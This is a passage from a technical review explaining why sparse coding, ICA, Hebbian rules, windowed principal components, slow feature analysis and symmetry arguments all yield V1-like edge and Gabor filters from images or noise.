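By the chain rule, the gradient of $F(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$ with respect to $\mathbf{w}$ is $\mathbf{x}\,f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$, which is exactly the weight change. Each patch therefore moves the weights a small step uphill on $F$, and over many patches the steps climb towards a maximum of its average. Since the weights could often raise this average just by growing, the simulations rescale them to length 1 after every step. The neuron then searches for

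$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert=1}\ \langle F(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean the average over patches. Statisticians call this kind of search projection pursuit. It looks for a direction in the data along which the values have an unusual distribution.

### Sparse coding and ICA as special cases

Sparse coding with only one unit reconstructs a patch as $y\,\mathbf{w}$ and minimizes

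$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - y\,\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + \lambda S(y)$$

with $y \ge 0$ and $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives

$$y + \lambda S'(y) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

and solving this for $y$ gives a response curve $g$. With the penalty $S(y) = y$, the solution is $y = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \lambda)$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a total input of 2 produces a response of 1.5, and a total input of 0.3 produces none. In a single unit, the sparseness penalty is simply a firing threshold.

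The learning step then holds $y$ fixed and changes $\mathbf{w}$ to reduce the error:

$$\Delta\mathbf{w} \propto (\mathbf{x} - y\,\mathbf{w})\,y = \mathbf{x}\,y - y^2\,\mathbf{w}$$

The last term only shortens the weight vector, which the rescaling undoes, so it doesn't affect the filter's shape. That leaves $\mathbf{x}\,g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$, a Hebbian rule in which $f$ is the response curve itself.

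In ICA, the outputs are linear and the plasticity rule is nonlinear. Versions of ICA that maximize kurtosis use $f(u) = u^3$. For versions like Bell and Sejnowski's, which pass the outputs through a logistic function, Brito and Gerstner use a downward-sloping S-curve, $f(u) = -\tanh u$.

Spherical k-means, which they do not discuss, comes close to the same form. Each patch changes only the centroid that fits it best, by an amount that depends on $\mathbf{x}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$. Competition among the centroids takes the place of the threshold.

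### Why such different functions choose the same direction

The functions $u^3$ and $-\tanh u$ can lead to the same filter, even though one rises and the other falls. To see why, suppose the data vary along two directions, each with variance 1, as they would after whitening. The values along one direction follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, and those along the other follow a Gaussian.

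| Average over the data | Laplacian direction | Gaussian direction |
|---|---|---|
| Square, $u^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth power, $u^4$ | 6 | 3 |
| Absolute value, $\lvert u\rvert$ | 0.71 | 0.80 |

With $f(u) = u^3$, the integral is $F(u) = u^4/4$, so the neuron maximizes the average fourth power and learns the Laplacian direction. A simplified version of the falling curve is $f(u) = -1$ for positive $u$ and $+1$ for negative $u$. Its integral is $F(u) = -\lvert u\rvert$, so the neuron minimizes the average absolute value and again learns the Laplacian direction.

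Both rules work because the variance is fixed, so many small values have to balance the Laplacian's extreme ones. The extreme values dominate the average fourth power and raise it, while the small values lower the average absolute value. A linear rule, $f(u) = u$, maximizes the average square, which is the same in both directions, so it does not select either one.

Brito and Gerstner turned this comparison into a selectivity index for any function $f$:

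$$SI = \frac{\langle F(l)\rangle - \langle F(g)\rangle}{\sigma_F}$$

Here $l$ is a Laplacian variable and $g$ a Gaussian one, both with variance 1, and $\sigma_F$ is the geometric mean of the root-mean-square sizes of $F(l)$ and $F(g)$. The index is about 0.13 for $u^3$ and 0.09 for the simplified falling curve. A positive value means the rule favors the heavier tails. For a linear rectifier, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, the index is positive for any threshold above zero. For the index to be positive with a quadratic rectifier that starts to weaken connections at 1, the rectifier must start to strengthen them below 3.5.

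Reversing the sign of $f$ reverses the sign of the index, so if a function is unsuitable, its negative should be suitable. In general, about half of all possible functions should be able to learn heavy-tailed features. The goal from which a modeller derives $f$ matters little as long as $f$ is suitable.

### Why edge filters have heavy-tailed outputs

A preference for heavy tails leads to edge filters only because of what photographs contain. Large parts of most photographs, such as sky or walls, change little from one pixel to the next. A small filter whose positive and negative weights cancel gives almost no output there. When a boundary crosses the filter at the right position and angle, the light side falls on the positive weights and the dark side on the negative ones, so the contributions add up. The filter's output is therefore close to zero for most patches and very large for a few.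 *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) gives a similar reason for expecting Gabor filters to produce mostly small outputs, with large ones at edges.

If a filter has random weights across the whole patch, nearly every patch contains something that affects its output. That output is the sum of many loosely related contributions, some positive and some negative, so its distribution tends towards a Gaussian. A small round filter responds to edges but covers only a short piece of each one, whereas an elongated filter can add up the contrast along a greater length.

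Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, measured the difference on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They learned Gabor filters with FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, then divided the average fourth power of the filters' outputs by the same average for random directions. In the example above, this ratio is 6 to 3, or 2. For the photographs, it tended towards a value above 2, although the estimates settled slowly as the patches grew larger.

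Strong tails also reduce the number of samples needed to find edges. Ricci and colleagues proved that, in artificial data with a single non-Gaussian direction among $d$ dimensions, FastICA needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find that direction in one step. On ImageNet patches, FastICA made clear progress with $2d^2$ samples. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, $d$ is 256, so $d^4$ is about 4.3 billion and $2d^2$ is about 131,000.

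### Ten functions tried on photographs

Brito and Gerstner tested their account on a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs, this time fully whitened. They began with five fixed patterns: random weights, two wave patterns that fill the patch, a round spot with a surrounding ring, and a Gabor filter. They calculated the average of $F$ for every pattern under each of five nonlinearities taken from existing models. The Gabor filter had the highest average under every nonlinearity.

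They then let single neurons learn from random starting weights, with four runs for each of ten functions.

| Function $f(u)$ | Model that uses it | Filter learned |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rectifier | cortical neurons and synapses | localized, oriented |
| Linear rectifier | sparse coding with $S = \lvert x\rvert$ | localized, oriented |
| Cauchy function | sparse coding with $S = \log(1+x^2)$ | localized, oriented |
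| Zero below a threshold, $u$ above it | sparse coding that counts active units | localized, oriented |
| $-\tanh u$ | ICA with a logistic function | localized, oriented |
| $u^3$ | ICA that maximizes kurtosis | localized, oriented |
| $-\sin u$ | none | localized, oriented |
| $u$ | linear neuron with linear plasticity | not selective |
| $\lvert u\rvert - 2$ where positive, otherwise 0 | none | localized, not oriented |
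| $-\cos u$ | none | localized, not oriented |

The sine function is the most telling case because it does not come from any theory of vision, yet neurons using it still learned edges. When Brito and Gerstner reversed the sign of the first seven functions, the neurons learned random-looking patterns, which have the least heavy-tailed outputs. They concluded that a neuron trained on whitened photographs can generally learn either a local edge detector or a random pattern that covers the patch.

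The exceptions also fit the theory. Learning with the linear function maximizes variance, which whitening has made equal in every direction. The last two functions are symmetric, with $f(u) = f(-u)$, so their integrals $F$ have opposite signs for positive and negative outputs. If every patch were as common as its photographic negative, the average of $F$ would be zero for all filters. Real photographs have a small imbalance between light and dark, which was enough to produce localized filters but not oriented ones.

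### One neuron is enough

These were all single neurons, so an edge filter can form without some of the properties that people associate with sparse coding. One is overcompleteness, the use of more units than pixels, which Brito and Gerstner say some had thought necessary. Another is sparse activity across a network, with only a few neurons active at a time. A single neuron needs only an output whose distribution over many patches has heavy tails. A third is faithful reconstruction, since one neuron cannot reconstruct much of a 256-pixel patch.

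Learning a varied set of filters requires a network. Single neurons settled mostly on horizontal or vertical edges, at random positions. All five of the main nonlinearities favoured these orientations and filters 3 to 4 pixels wide. To make neurons learn different filters, Brito and Gerstner added inhibitory connections that grow stronger between neurons that tend to fire together. With 50 neurons, the receptive fields spread over the patch, except at its borders, and some took on oblique orientations. With 1,000 neurons, they covered the full range of positions and orientations and varied more in length.

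In such a network, each neuron in effect learns from whatever part of the patch the others have not yet represented. The simulation only approximated sparse coding, because Brito and Gerstner left out one term of the learning rule that a neuron could not compute from its own connections. They had no theoretical justification for the omission but found that it did not qualitatively change the receptive fields.

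They also ran the model on recorded speech, on the outputs of simulated complex cells, and on pairs of unrelated patches that imitated misaligned eyes. In each case, the learned receptive field had a longer-tailed output than the comparison patterns and scored highest with all five nonlinearities. This may explain why the five algorithms that Saxe and colleagues compared also agreed on sound and touch.

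### Preprocessing and network size

The example with two directions depended on equal variances. If whitening is imperfect and leaves the Gaussian direction with a variance of 1.5, its average fourth power is $3 \times 1.5^2 = 6.75$, which exceeds the Laplacian direction's 6. A modest excess of variance is therefore enough to make the neuron learn the Gaussian direction instead of the heavy-tailed one.

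Something similar happens with the filter that Olshausen and Field applied to their images before sparse coding. It would whiten images whose amplitude falls in inverse proportion to spatial frequency, but the amplitude in their photographs falls somewhat faster, so the low frequencies keep some extra variance. When Brito and Gerstner used this filter instead of full whitening, small networks learned broad patterns that resembled principal components. In a network of 1,000 neurons, competition pushed many neurons away from these patterns, and more localized filters appeared.

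The choice of nonlinearity affected filter shape less than the whitening or the number of neurons did. The quadratic rectifier gave somewhat longer filters than the linear one, and sparse coding that counts active units gave shorter ones. Brito and Gerstner therefore suggest that the differences between published sparse coding and ICA filters probably come from preprocessing and network size. Bell and Sejnowski's results on Olshausen's preprocessed images also support this explanation.

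The way researchers display filters can also make a model look closer to V1 than it is. Karklin and Lewicki, in *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, point out that many papers show filters as they look in the whitened images rather than in the original ones. They trained sparse coding on photographs without whitening and analysed the filters in the original image space. The learned basis functions and filters were much less varied than simple cells. Apart from a few broad ones, the basis functions were all edges with one light and one dark stripe, and the corresponding filters clustered at high spatial frequencies.

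Karklin and Lewicki then added a second layer that adjusts the expected size of the coefficients to each patch. The filters now covered a wider range of scales and included both bar and edge detectors, much like those that sparse coding learns from whitened images. This change of model did make a large difference, but they suggest it worked by evening out the scale of different directions, as whitening does. Even this model had too few filters for low spatial frequencies.

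Since the retina does not seem to whiten images fully, a brain that used this rule would need to handle the remaining correlations. *Learning what matters* (de Brito and Gerstner, 2024) later introduced a rule that ignores pairwise correlations. The rule weakens connections in a way that cancels the effect of those correlations, leaving the neuron sensitive to higher-order structure.

### Edge filters without photographs

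If heavy-tailed edge responses are what matter, other images with sharp edges should work as well as photographs. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, showed that they do. Before a young animal's eyes open, waves of activity spread across its retina without any light. Albert and colleagues imitated their general form with a simple simulation:

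1. Mark a random fraction $p$ of the points on a grid as able to become active.
2. Choose a random place and activate all the marked points within a radius $r$.
3. Activate any other marked point that has at least $t$ active points within that radius, and continue until the activity stops spreading.
4. Start further waves until more than 20% of the marked points are active.

The resulting patterns are irregular blobs with sharp boundaries. Albert and colleagues applied FastICA to 10,000 patches from these patterns and obtained localized, oriented filters resembling V1 receptive fields. Images from a more realistic simulation of retinal waves also gave V1-like filters. Changing $p$ and $t$ altered how narrowly the filters were tuned to orientation.

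They also tried two kinds of noise. In white noise, where every pixel is independent, neither ICA nor principal components analysis found any structure. The second kind had pairwise correlations similar to those of natural images but no edges. Principal components analysis found broad patterns in it, but ICA again found nothing. The blobs therefore worked because of their edges, and matching the pairwise correlations of natural images was not enough.

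Albert and colleagues proposed that the brain might use one learning method both on its own activity before the eyes open and on the outside world afterward. In *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, Behpour, Field and Albert (2021) acknowledge that retinal waves do not easily explain why monkeys have many cells that compare the two eyes' images within days of birth, because the waves in the two eyes are not correlated. They suggest that waves in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between retina and cortex, would be better training patterns because they are correlated across the layers for the two eyes. The simulations show only that these patterns could be used for training, so it remains uncertain whether animals learn this way.

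### Recent theories of localized receptive fields

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied why filters become localized in networks with no sparseness or independence objective. They trained a small network to distinguish two kinds of artificial image, one with a finer texture than the other. They made the images from smooth random noise, using a function that sharpened gentle changes in brightness into edges. About half of the 100 hidden units developed localized receptive fields, and the rest developed wave patterns. When Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same pairwise correlations, no unit became localized. This supports the view that higher-order structure in the input matters more than the stated objective.

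In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) derived equations for early learning in a single neuron trained on a similar task. Their results limit the role of heavy tails in explaining localized receptive fields. They describe each pixel's distribution by its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and −2 for a pixel that is always either black or white. The neuron learned a localized receptive field when the pixels' excess kurtosis was sufficiently negative, and a wave pattern when it was sufficiently positive. It also learned a wave from data whose weighted sums have infinite kurtosis, and Lufkin and colleagues concluded that the kurtosis of a neuron's total input is the wrong measure for explaining localization.

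That last result is consistent with Brito and Gerstner's account, which requires some directions to have heavier tails than others, as they do in photographs. In the data that Lufkin and colleagues used, the tails have the same shape in every direction. After whitening, the average of $F$ would be the same for every filter, so Hebbian learning would not favor any filter over another.

The result for individual pixels is harder to fit into their account. If every pixel is black or white, the output of a filter that covers only a few pixels has lighter tails than a Gaussian, while the output of a filter spread over many pixels is nearly Gaussian. The localized filter still has the less Gaussian output, but because its tails are light rather than heavy. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the excess kurtosis of the units' total inputs did fall as the receptive fields became localized. But in networks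 trained on photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that kurtosis rose sharply just as Gabor filters formed. Heavy tails therefore seem to be characteristic of edges in photographs, not a general requirement for localized filters.

ICA can learn localized filters from a wider range of inputs than these networks can. Lufkin and colleagues found that FastICA did so even from pixels with strongly positive excess kurtosis, because it searches for any departure from a Gaussian. Their own theory explains why Gabor filters are localized but not why they are oriented, since the receptive fields in their model had no preferred orientation. Localization in the brain may also have a simpler cause. Each cortical neuron receives connections from only a limited area, and Brito and Gerstner point out that this could keep its receptive field small without any contribution from higher-order statistics.

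## Edge filters from windowed principal components and from slowness

Principal components analysis finds the filters whose outputs vary the most. Applied to patches of photographs, it gives waves that cover the whole patch, or small edge and bar detectors if the patches fade out towards their borders. Slow feature analysis (SFA) finds functions of the input whose outputs change as slowly as possible over time while still varying. Its units behave like complex cells, and the stimuli that excite them most look like Gabor filters. Both methods give these results even on random noise, so neither needs the heavy-tailed edge responses that explain why sparse coding and ICA agree.

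### Why principal components of photographs are waves

The first principal component of a set of patches is the filter of length 1 whose output has the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among all filters at right angles to the first, and so on. *Natural Image Statistics*, a textbook by Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), shows the first 320 components of patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The first few are broad gradients that somewhat resemble very blurred edges. Most of the rest are fine ripples that fill the patch and have no clear orientation.

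The components are waves because the statistics of photographs do not depend on position. Two neighbouring pixels are as strongly correlated on the left of a patch as on the right, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them. In one dimension, one can write it as $c(x-x')$, with $c(-z) = c(z)$. A principal component is a pattern that keeps its shape when multiplied by the covariance matrix, and the factor by which its size changes is its variance. A wave of any frequency $\beta$ and phase $\alpha$ has this property:

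$$\sum_x c(x-x')\sin(\beta x+\alpha) = \Big[\sum_z c(z)\cos\beta z\Big]\sin(\beta x'+\alpha)$$

The bracket does not depend on position, so the output is the same wave scaled by a constant. A small edge filter would come out blurred and wider, so it cannot be a principal component. The result is approximate for real patches because they have borders.

The bracket also doesn't contain the phase, so waves of the same frequency but different phases have the same variance. Waves of similar frequency have nearly the same variance. Any mixture of components with equal variance is an equally good component, so the data do not determine most of the components, and their appearance depends on chance differences between samples. When Hyvärinen and his co-authors computed the 100th component from ten random samples of patches, they got ten different patterns.

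Hyvärinen and colleagues call the performance of principal components as a model of V1 "disappointing" and attribute this to the method's use of covariances alone. Covariances carry the same information as the average power spectrum, which measures how strongly each frequency is present. They don't include the phases, which describe how the waves line up, and an edge is a place where many waves line up. To show how much phases matter, the researchers combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. The result looked more like the photograph that had supplied the phases.

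### What a window does

The argument for waves requires every position to be alike. Multiplying each patch by a Gaussian window, which is 1 in the middle and falls towards zero at the borders, makes pixels near the border vary less than those in the middle. A filter must then put most of its weight in the middle to have a large variance.

One case has an exact solution. Suppose the input is white noise smoothed with a Gaussian of standard deviation $s$, so that the covariance of two pixels is proportional to $\exp[-(x-x')^2/4s^2]$. After multiplication by a window of standard deviation $\sigma$, the covariance becomes

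$$K(x,x') = \exp\left[-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(x-x')^2}{4s^2} - \frac{x'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The principal components are then Hermite functions, which are polynomials multiplied by a Gaussian:

$$\phi_n(x) = H_n(x/\tau)\,e^{-x^2/2\tau^2}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

The first three polynomials are $H_0(u) = 1$, $H_1(u) = 2u$ and $H_2(u) = 4u^2-2$. In two dimensions, each component is the product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$, and its order is the sum of their orders. The variances below are for $\sigma = 6$ and $s = 3$ pixels.

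| Order | Number of components | Shape | Variance, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | round blob | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | horizontal edge, vertical edge | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | horizontal bar, vertical bar, four-lobed clover | 0.15 |

The two edges are exactly the first derivatives of the blob. The bars only resemble its second derivatives. Along the line across the stripes, with $u = x/\tau$, the second derivative is proportional to $(u^2-1)e^{-u^2/2}$ and the bar to $(2u^2-1)e^{-u^2/2}$.

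Components of the same order have equal variance, so mixtures of them are equally good components. Mixing the two edges can give an edge at any angle. Mixing the three second-order patterns can give a bar at any angle, but also a ring or a clover.

### Sanger's receptive fields

Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, obtained such filters seven years before Olshausen and Field published their sparse coding model. He introduced a version of Hebbian learning that finds principal components in order of decreasing variance. Each output neuron learns from the part of the input that earlier neurons don't represent. He proved that the neurons converge to the leading components from random starting weights.

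For his receptive field example, Sanger generated 64 by 64 pixel images of random noise instead of using photographs. He smoothed them with a Gaussian of standard deviation 3 pixels and multiplied them by a Gaussian window of standard deviation 6 pixels. The table above uses these values, which give a $\tau$ of about 4 pixels. He trained a network with 4,096 inputs and 16 outputs on 2,000 of these images.

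Sanger plotted cross-sections of the first, third and sixth filters, which by the calculation above should be of order 0, 1 and 2. He found the first similar to the receptive fields of cells in the retina and the other two similar to those of simple cells. Many of the remaining filters matched no known receptive field in primate visual cortex. He wrote that he had no evidence that the visual system develops by a rule like his. He claimed only that simple rules can produce the observed shapes.

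The same sequence appeared in another of his examples. The input was an image made of short horizontal and vertical lines. He cut it into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and applied a window with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. The four filters were a blob, a horizontal edge detector, a vertical edge detector, and a bar detector.

Photographs give similar components. In *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves*, Baddeley and Hancock (1991) found a Gaussian followed by horizontal and vertical derivative operators of increasing order. Two of the components were bar detectors whose orientation selectivity was similar to estimates from experiments on human perception. In *The principal components of natural images*, Hancock, Baddeley and Smith (1992) also reported components like derivatives of Gaussians and compared them to operators found in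 visual cortex. The components of natural images did not depend on scale, but those of text images did, and one of the text components responded to the gaps between words.

### How close these filters come to Gabor filters and to V1

The edge components are a limiting case of the Gabor function. When the wavelength is much longer than the envelope's width, $\sin(kx)$ is close to $kx$ wherever the envelope is not near zero. The Gabor filter then becomes $x$ times a Gaussian, and no measurement of a real cell could distinguish the two.

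The bar components fit less well and are "Gabor-like" only in the loose sense. In a Gabor filter with a central stripe, that stripe is always the strongest, because the envelope fades on both sides. In the second-order component, the two outer stripes are about 1.15 times as strong as the middle one, compared with 0.45 times in a true second derivative of a Gaussian. Higher-order components have more stripes, and the outermost are again the strongest.

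The main objection is that the filters are small only because of the window. Doubling the width of Sanger's window would increase $\tau$ from 4.0 to 5.9 pixels, and removing the window would bring back the waves. All the components also share one centre, whereas sparse coding and ICA learn filters at many positions within a patch without having those positions specified in advance.

Windowed principal components can match selected simple cells but not the population. The limited reach of a cortical neuron's connections could supply the window, which would account for localization and allow a V1 neuron to become an edge detector simply by maximizing the variance of its output. But the method also produces clovers and other shapes that physiologists do not find.

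These results show that a filter can have the right shape without any edges in its training data. Every linear filter has Gaussian outputs on Sanger's noise, so ICA would find nothing in it, as with the edgeless noise that Albert and colleagues tried.

### Slow feature analysis

The idea behind slowness is that the things an animal needs to know about change more slowly than the signals from its eyes. When a person looks at a tree, the tree stays the same, but every small eye movement changes the light reaching each receptor. If the brain computed quantities that stayed steady through these changes, they would probably describe the tree rather than the light at each receptor.

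Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, tested whether this goal could account for cells in V1. Given an input $\mathbf{x}(t)$ that changes over time, SFA looks for functions $g_j$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(\mathbf{x}(t))$ minimize

$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle$$

where the dot is the rate of change and the angle brackets are an average over time. The outputs have to satisfy three constraints:

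$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } i<j$$

Without the second constraint, the best solution would be a constant output. The third makes each function represent something new and orders the functions from slowest to fastest. The functions also have to work from the current input alone, so they cannot produce a slow output by averaging over time.

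For linear functions, $y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^T A\,\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^T B\,\mathbf{w}}, \qquad A = \langle\dot{\mathbf{x}}\dot{\mathbf{x}}^T\rangle, \quad B = \langle\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^T\rangle$$

Here $B$ is the covariance matrix of the input, and $A$ is the same matrix for its rate of change. The solutions are the vectors that satisfy the generalized eigenvalue problem

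$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda B\mathbf{w}$$

and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the $\Delta$ of its output. For example, let one source be $\sqrt{2}\sin t$ and another $\sqrt{2}\sin 10t$, and let the two inputs be their sum and their difference. Both inputs fluctuate rapidly. The eigenvalues are 1 and 100, and the vector for the smaller one adds the two inputs, which cancels the fast source and leaves the slow one.

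SFA is closely related to principal components analysis. If the input is white, $B$ is the identity matrix, and the slow features are the principal components of the input's rate of change, in order of increasing variance. Like principal components analysis, SFA finds the globally best solution in one calculation.

To find nonlinear functions, Berkes and Wiskott expanded the input to all polynomials of degree 2. They added every square and every product of two inputs to the list of inputs, then solved the linear problem on the longer list. They needed the squares because a complex cell's response hardly changes when the stripes of a stimulus shift, and a linear filter cannot do this. The standard model of a complex cell takes two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs and adds them. The sum stays nearly constant as the stripes shift because $\sin^2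 + \cos^2 = 1$.

### What Berkes and Wiskott found

Their 36 photographs showed trees, flowers, animals, water and similar subjects. To imitate a moving eye, they slid, rotated and zoomed a square window over each photograph, then rescaled its contents to 16 by 16 pixels. Between frames, the window typically shifted 3.56 pixels in each direction and turned about 7 degrees. They produced 250,000 frames in sequences of 100. Each input was a pair of successive frames, or 512 numbers, which principal components analysis reduced to 100. Adding the squares and pairwise products of these 100 numbers gave 5,150 inputs.

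A quadratic unit has no single image of weights to compare with a simple cell's map, so Berkes and Wiskott calculated its optimal stimulus, the pair of frames of a given total energy that produces the strongest response. For nearly all of the 100 slowest units, the optimal stimulus looked like a Gabor filter.

They then showed each unit a drifting grating. A simple cell's response rises and falls as the stripes pass, while a complex cell's response stays fairly steady. Physiologists classify a cell as complex if the ratio of its fluctuation at the grating's frequency to its average response is below 1. For the SFA units, this ratio was at most 0.16. Of the 100 units, 98 had both a Gabor-like optimal stimulus and a steady response. The other two responded to the average brightness and to its square.

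Several finer properties also matched V1. Some units preferred one direction of motion. Ten responded clearly less when a grating became too long, and seven when it became too wide. Four responded to edges without preferring any orientation, like some cells in the cortex. The clearest mismatch was that the spatial frequencies to which the units responded varied much less than in real complex cells. Berkes and Wiskott thought the small patches and the reduction to 100 inputs might be partly responsible.

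These results do not explain simple cells. Any quadratic unit is equivalent to a set of linear filters whose squared outputs are added with positive or negative weights, plus a linear term. If complex cells collect input from simple cells, these filters should look like simple cells, but Berkes and Wiskott report that typically only a few do. They suggest that the brain might learn simple cells by some other principle and then use slowness to combine them.

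The units' outputs were also sparse, although SFA does not optimize for sparseness. Their average kurtosis was 12.85, against 0.42 for the input. Berkes and Wiskott attribute this to the units' selectivity, but squaring must also contribute, since the square of a Gaussian variable has an excess kurtosis of 12. Sparse activity in a complex cell therefore would not show that the cell was optimized for sparseness.

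### Noise in place of photographs

Berkes and Wiskott next tested which parts of their set-up mattered, using single frames instead of pairs and studying the 50 slowest units. They first varied the movements. Gabor-like optimal stimuli appeared whenever the window shifted across the photographs, even without rotation or zoom. With rotation alone, or rotation and zoom, the optimal stimuli were circular patterns, and with zoom alone they had small black or white spots in the centre, neither of which is found in V1.

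Berkes and Wiskott then repeated all the simulations with random noise that had the power spectrum of natural images, and the results were almost identical. The simulations with shifts again gave Gabor-like optimal stimuli, and all but two of the units had steady responses to drifting gratings. Natural images were therefore not needed, and they concluded that pairwise correlations seem to be enough for learning the receptive fields of complex cells.

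Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so the sum of the squared outputs of a sine and a cosine filter stays almost constant while an image moves. This is true of both photographs and noise, so a slow unit can use it as long as the input moves, even if the input has no edges.

Localization again came partly from the set-up. With shifts alone, the optimal stimuli tended to fill the patch. They became more compact when the window also zoomed, and especially when it rotated, probably because a small group of stripes tolerates a change of angle better than a large one. Berkes and Wiskott expected even the compact stimuli to grow with the patch, because neither the algorithm nor the statistics of natural images sets an absolute size. They point out that principal components also grow with the patch, while ICA filters do not.

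In two further experiments, they showed that reducing the input did not cause the result, and that the order of the units affected its details. Mixing the 100 slowest units at random gave units that were just as slow as a group. These still had Gabor-like optimal stimuli and steady responses, but some responded to several unrelated orientations and frequencies, unlike complex cells. Slowness alone was enough for the general resemblance to V1, but the closer match required each unit to be as slow as possible given the ones before it.

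### Temporal coherence

Another approach to slowness does give simple cells. Hurri and Hyvärinen, in *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, trained linear filters on natural videos so that the strength of each output, regardless of its sign, would be similar from one moment to the next. They maximized

$$\sum_k \big\langle g(y_k(t))\; g(y_k(t-\Delta t)) \big\rangle$$

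where $y_k$ is the output of filter $k$ and $g$ measures its strength, for example $g(y) = y^2$. The outputs had to have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with one another.

Ignoring the sign of the output is essential. When an edge moves a short way across a Gabor filter, its light side may pass from the positive stripe to the negative one, so the output can change from 1 to −1 while its strength stays the same. Hyvärinen and his co-authors describe a control experiment in which the filters maximized the correlation of the outputs themselves, which amounts to linear SFA. The resulting filters were waves that resembled a Fourier basis.

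Hurri and Hyvärinen used 200,000 samples of 16 by 16 pixels, with a delay of 40 milliseconds. The filters were localized and oriented and came in several sizes. In the textbook's comparison of 6,000 such filters with 6,000 from ICA, the two sets had similar distributions of preferred frequency, preferred orientation and bandwidth, although slightly fewer of the temporal-coherence filters had high frequencies. Hurri and Hyvärinen therefore present temporal coherence as "an alternative to sparse coding".

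The alternative is closely related to sparse coding. With $g(y) = y^2$ and no delay, the objective is the average fourth power of the output, as in some versions of ICA. Hurri and Hyvärinen knew this, so they made sure that successive frames differed. They filtered the videos to emphasize change, and in a control experiment they removed from each later patch whatever it shared with the earlier one. The filters were still similar. They lost their localization and some of their orientation selectivity when the delay reached half a second to a second, and became noise patterns when the two patches came from random times.

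These controls show that the learning depends on time, but they do not separate coherence from heavy tails. Hurri and Hyvärinen interpret their outputs as signals whose variance rises and falls over time. Such a signal has the form $y(t) = a(t)\,z(t)$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, independent from moment to moment, and $a$ changes slowly. Then

$$\langle y^2(t)\,y^2(t-\Delta t)\rangle \approx \langle a^4\rangle, \qquad \langle y^4\rangle = 3\langle a^4\rangle$$

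so the filter with the most coherent output also has the highest kurtosis. If, for instance, $a^2$ is 4 for a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1 and the average fourth power is 12, against 3 for a Gaussian. An edge that stays in view for a while produces both effects. Coherence and sparseness are different goals for a visual system, but in natural videos they favour much the same filters.

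Temporal coherence is also part of SFA, because minimizing the change in an output of fixed variance is the same as maximizing $\langle y(t)\,y(t-1)\rangle$. Berkes and Wiskott show that if $y$ is a sum of squared filter outputs, this objective splits into two parts. One is Hurri and Hyvärinen's objective for the individual filters. The other is larger when one filter is active just after another, as when an edge moves from the first filter to the second, so it encourages filters to represent the shifted versions of the same feature that a complex cell needs.

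### Similar filters from symmetry, without learning

Edge and bar filters can also come from a mathematical argument that uses neither images nor learning. In *Scale and the differential structure of images*, Florack and colleagues started from natural constraints on the first stage of a visual system, which has to process an image before anything is known about its content. They concluded that the appropriate filters are Gaussians and their derivatives.

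One version of the argument starts by requiring the system to apply the same linear filter everywhere, because an object can appear at any position. Such a filter multiplies each spatial frequency $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ in the image by a factor. The remaining requirements determine that factor:

1. Blurring by an amount $t_1$ and then by $t_2$ should equal blurring by $t_1+t_2$. The factor must then have the form $e^{-t\,h(\boldsymbol{\omega})}$.
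2. No orientation is special, so $h$ depends only on the size of the frequency, $\lvert\boldsymbol{\omega}\rvert$.
3. No scale is special, so $h$ is a power, $\lvert\boldsymbol{\omega}\rvert^p$, up to a constant.
4. A horizontal blur followed by a vertical one should give the full two-dimensional blur. This is possible only if $p = 2$.

The factor $e^{-t\lvert\boldsymbol{\omega}\rvert^2}$ is the frequency response of a Gaussian filter, which blurs the image. Describing how brightness changes around a point also requires derivatives, as in a Taylor series. Differentiating the blurred image is equivalent to filtering the original with the derivative of a Gaussian. The first derivative responds to edges and the second to bars.

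Many simple cells have receptive fields that are more elongated than the derivatives of a round Gaussian. Lindeberg's model of simple cells extends the argument to surfaces seen at an angle. Tilting a surface away from the viewer compresses its image in one direction, so a system that treats tilted and face-on surfaces in the same way must include stretched Gaussians among its filters. The derivatives of these Gaussians across their long axis are narrow, oriented filters much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

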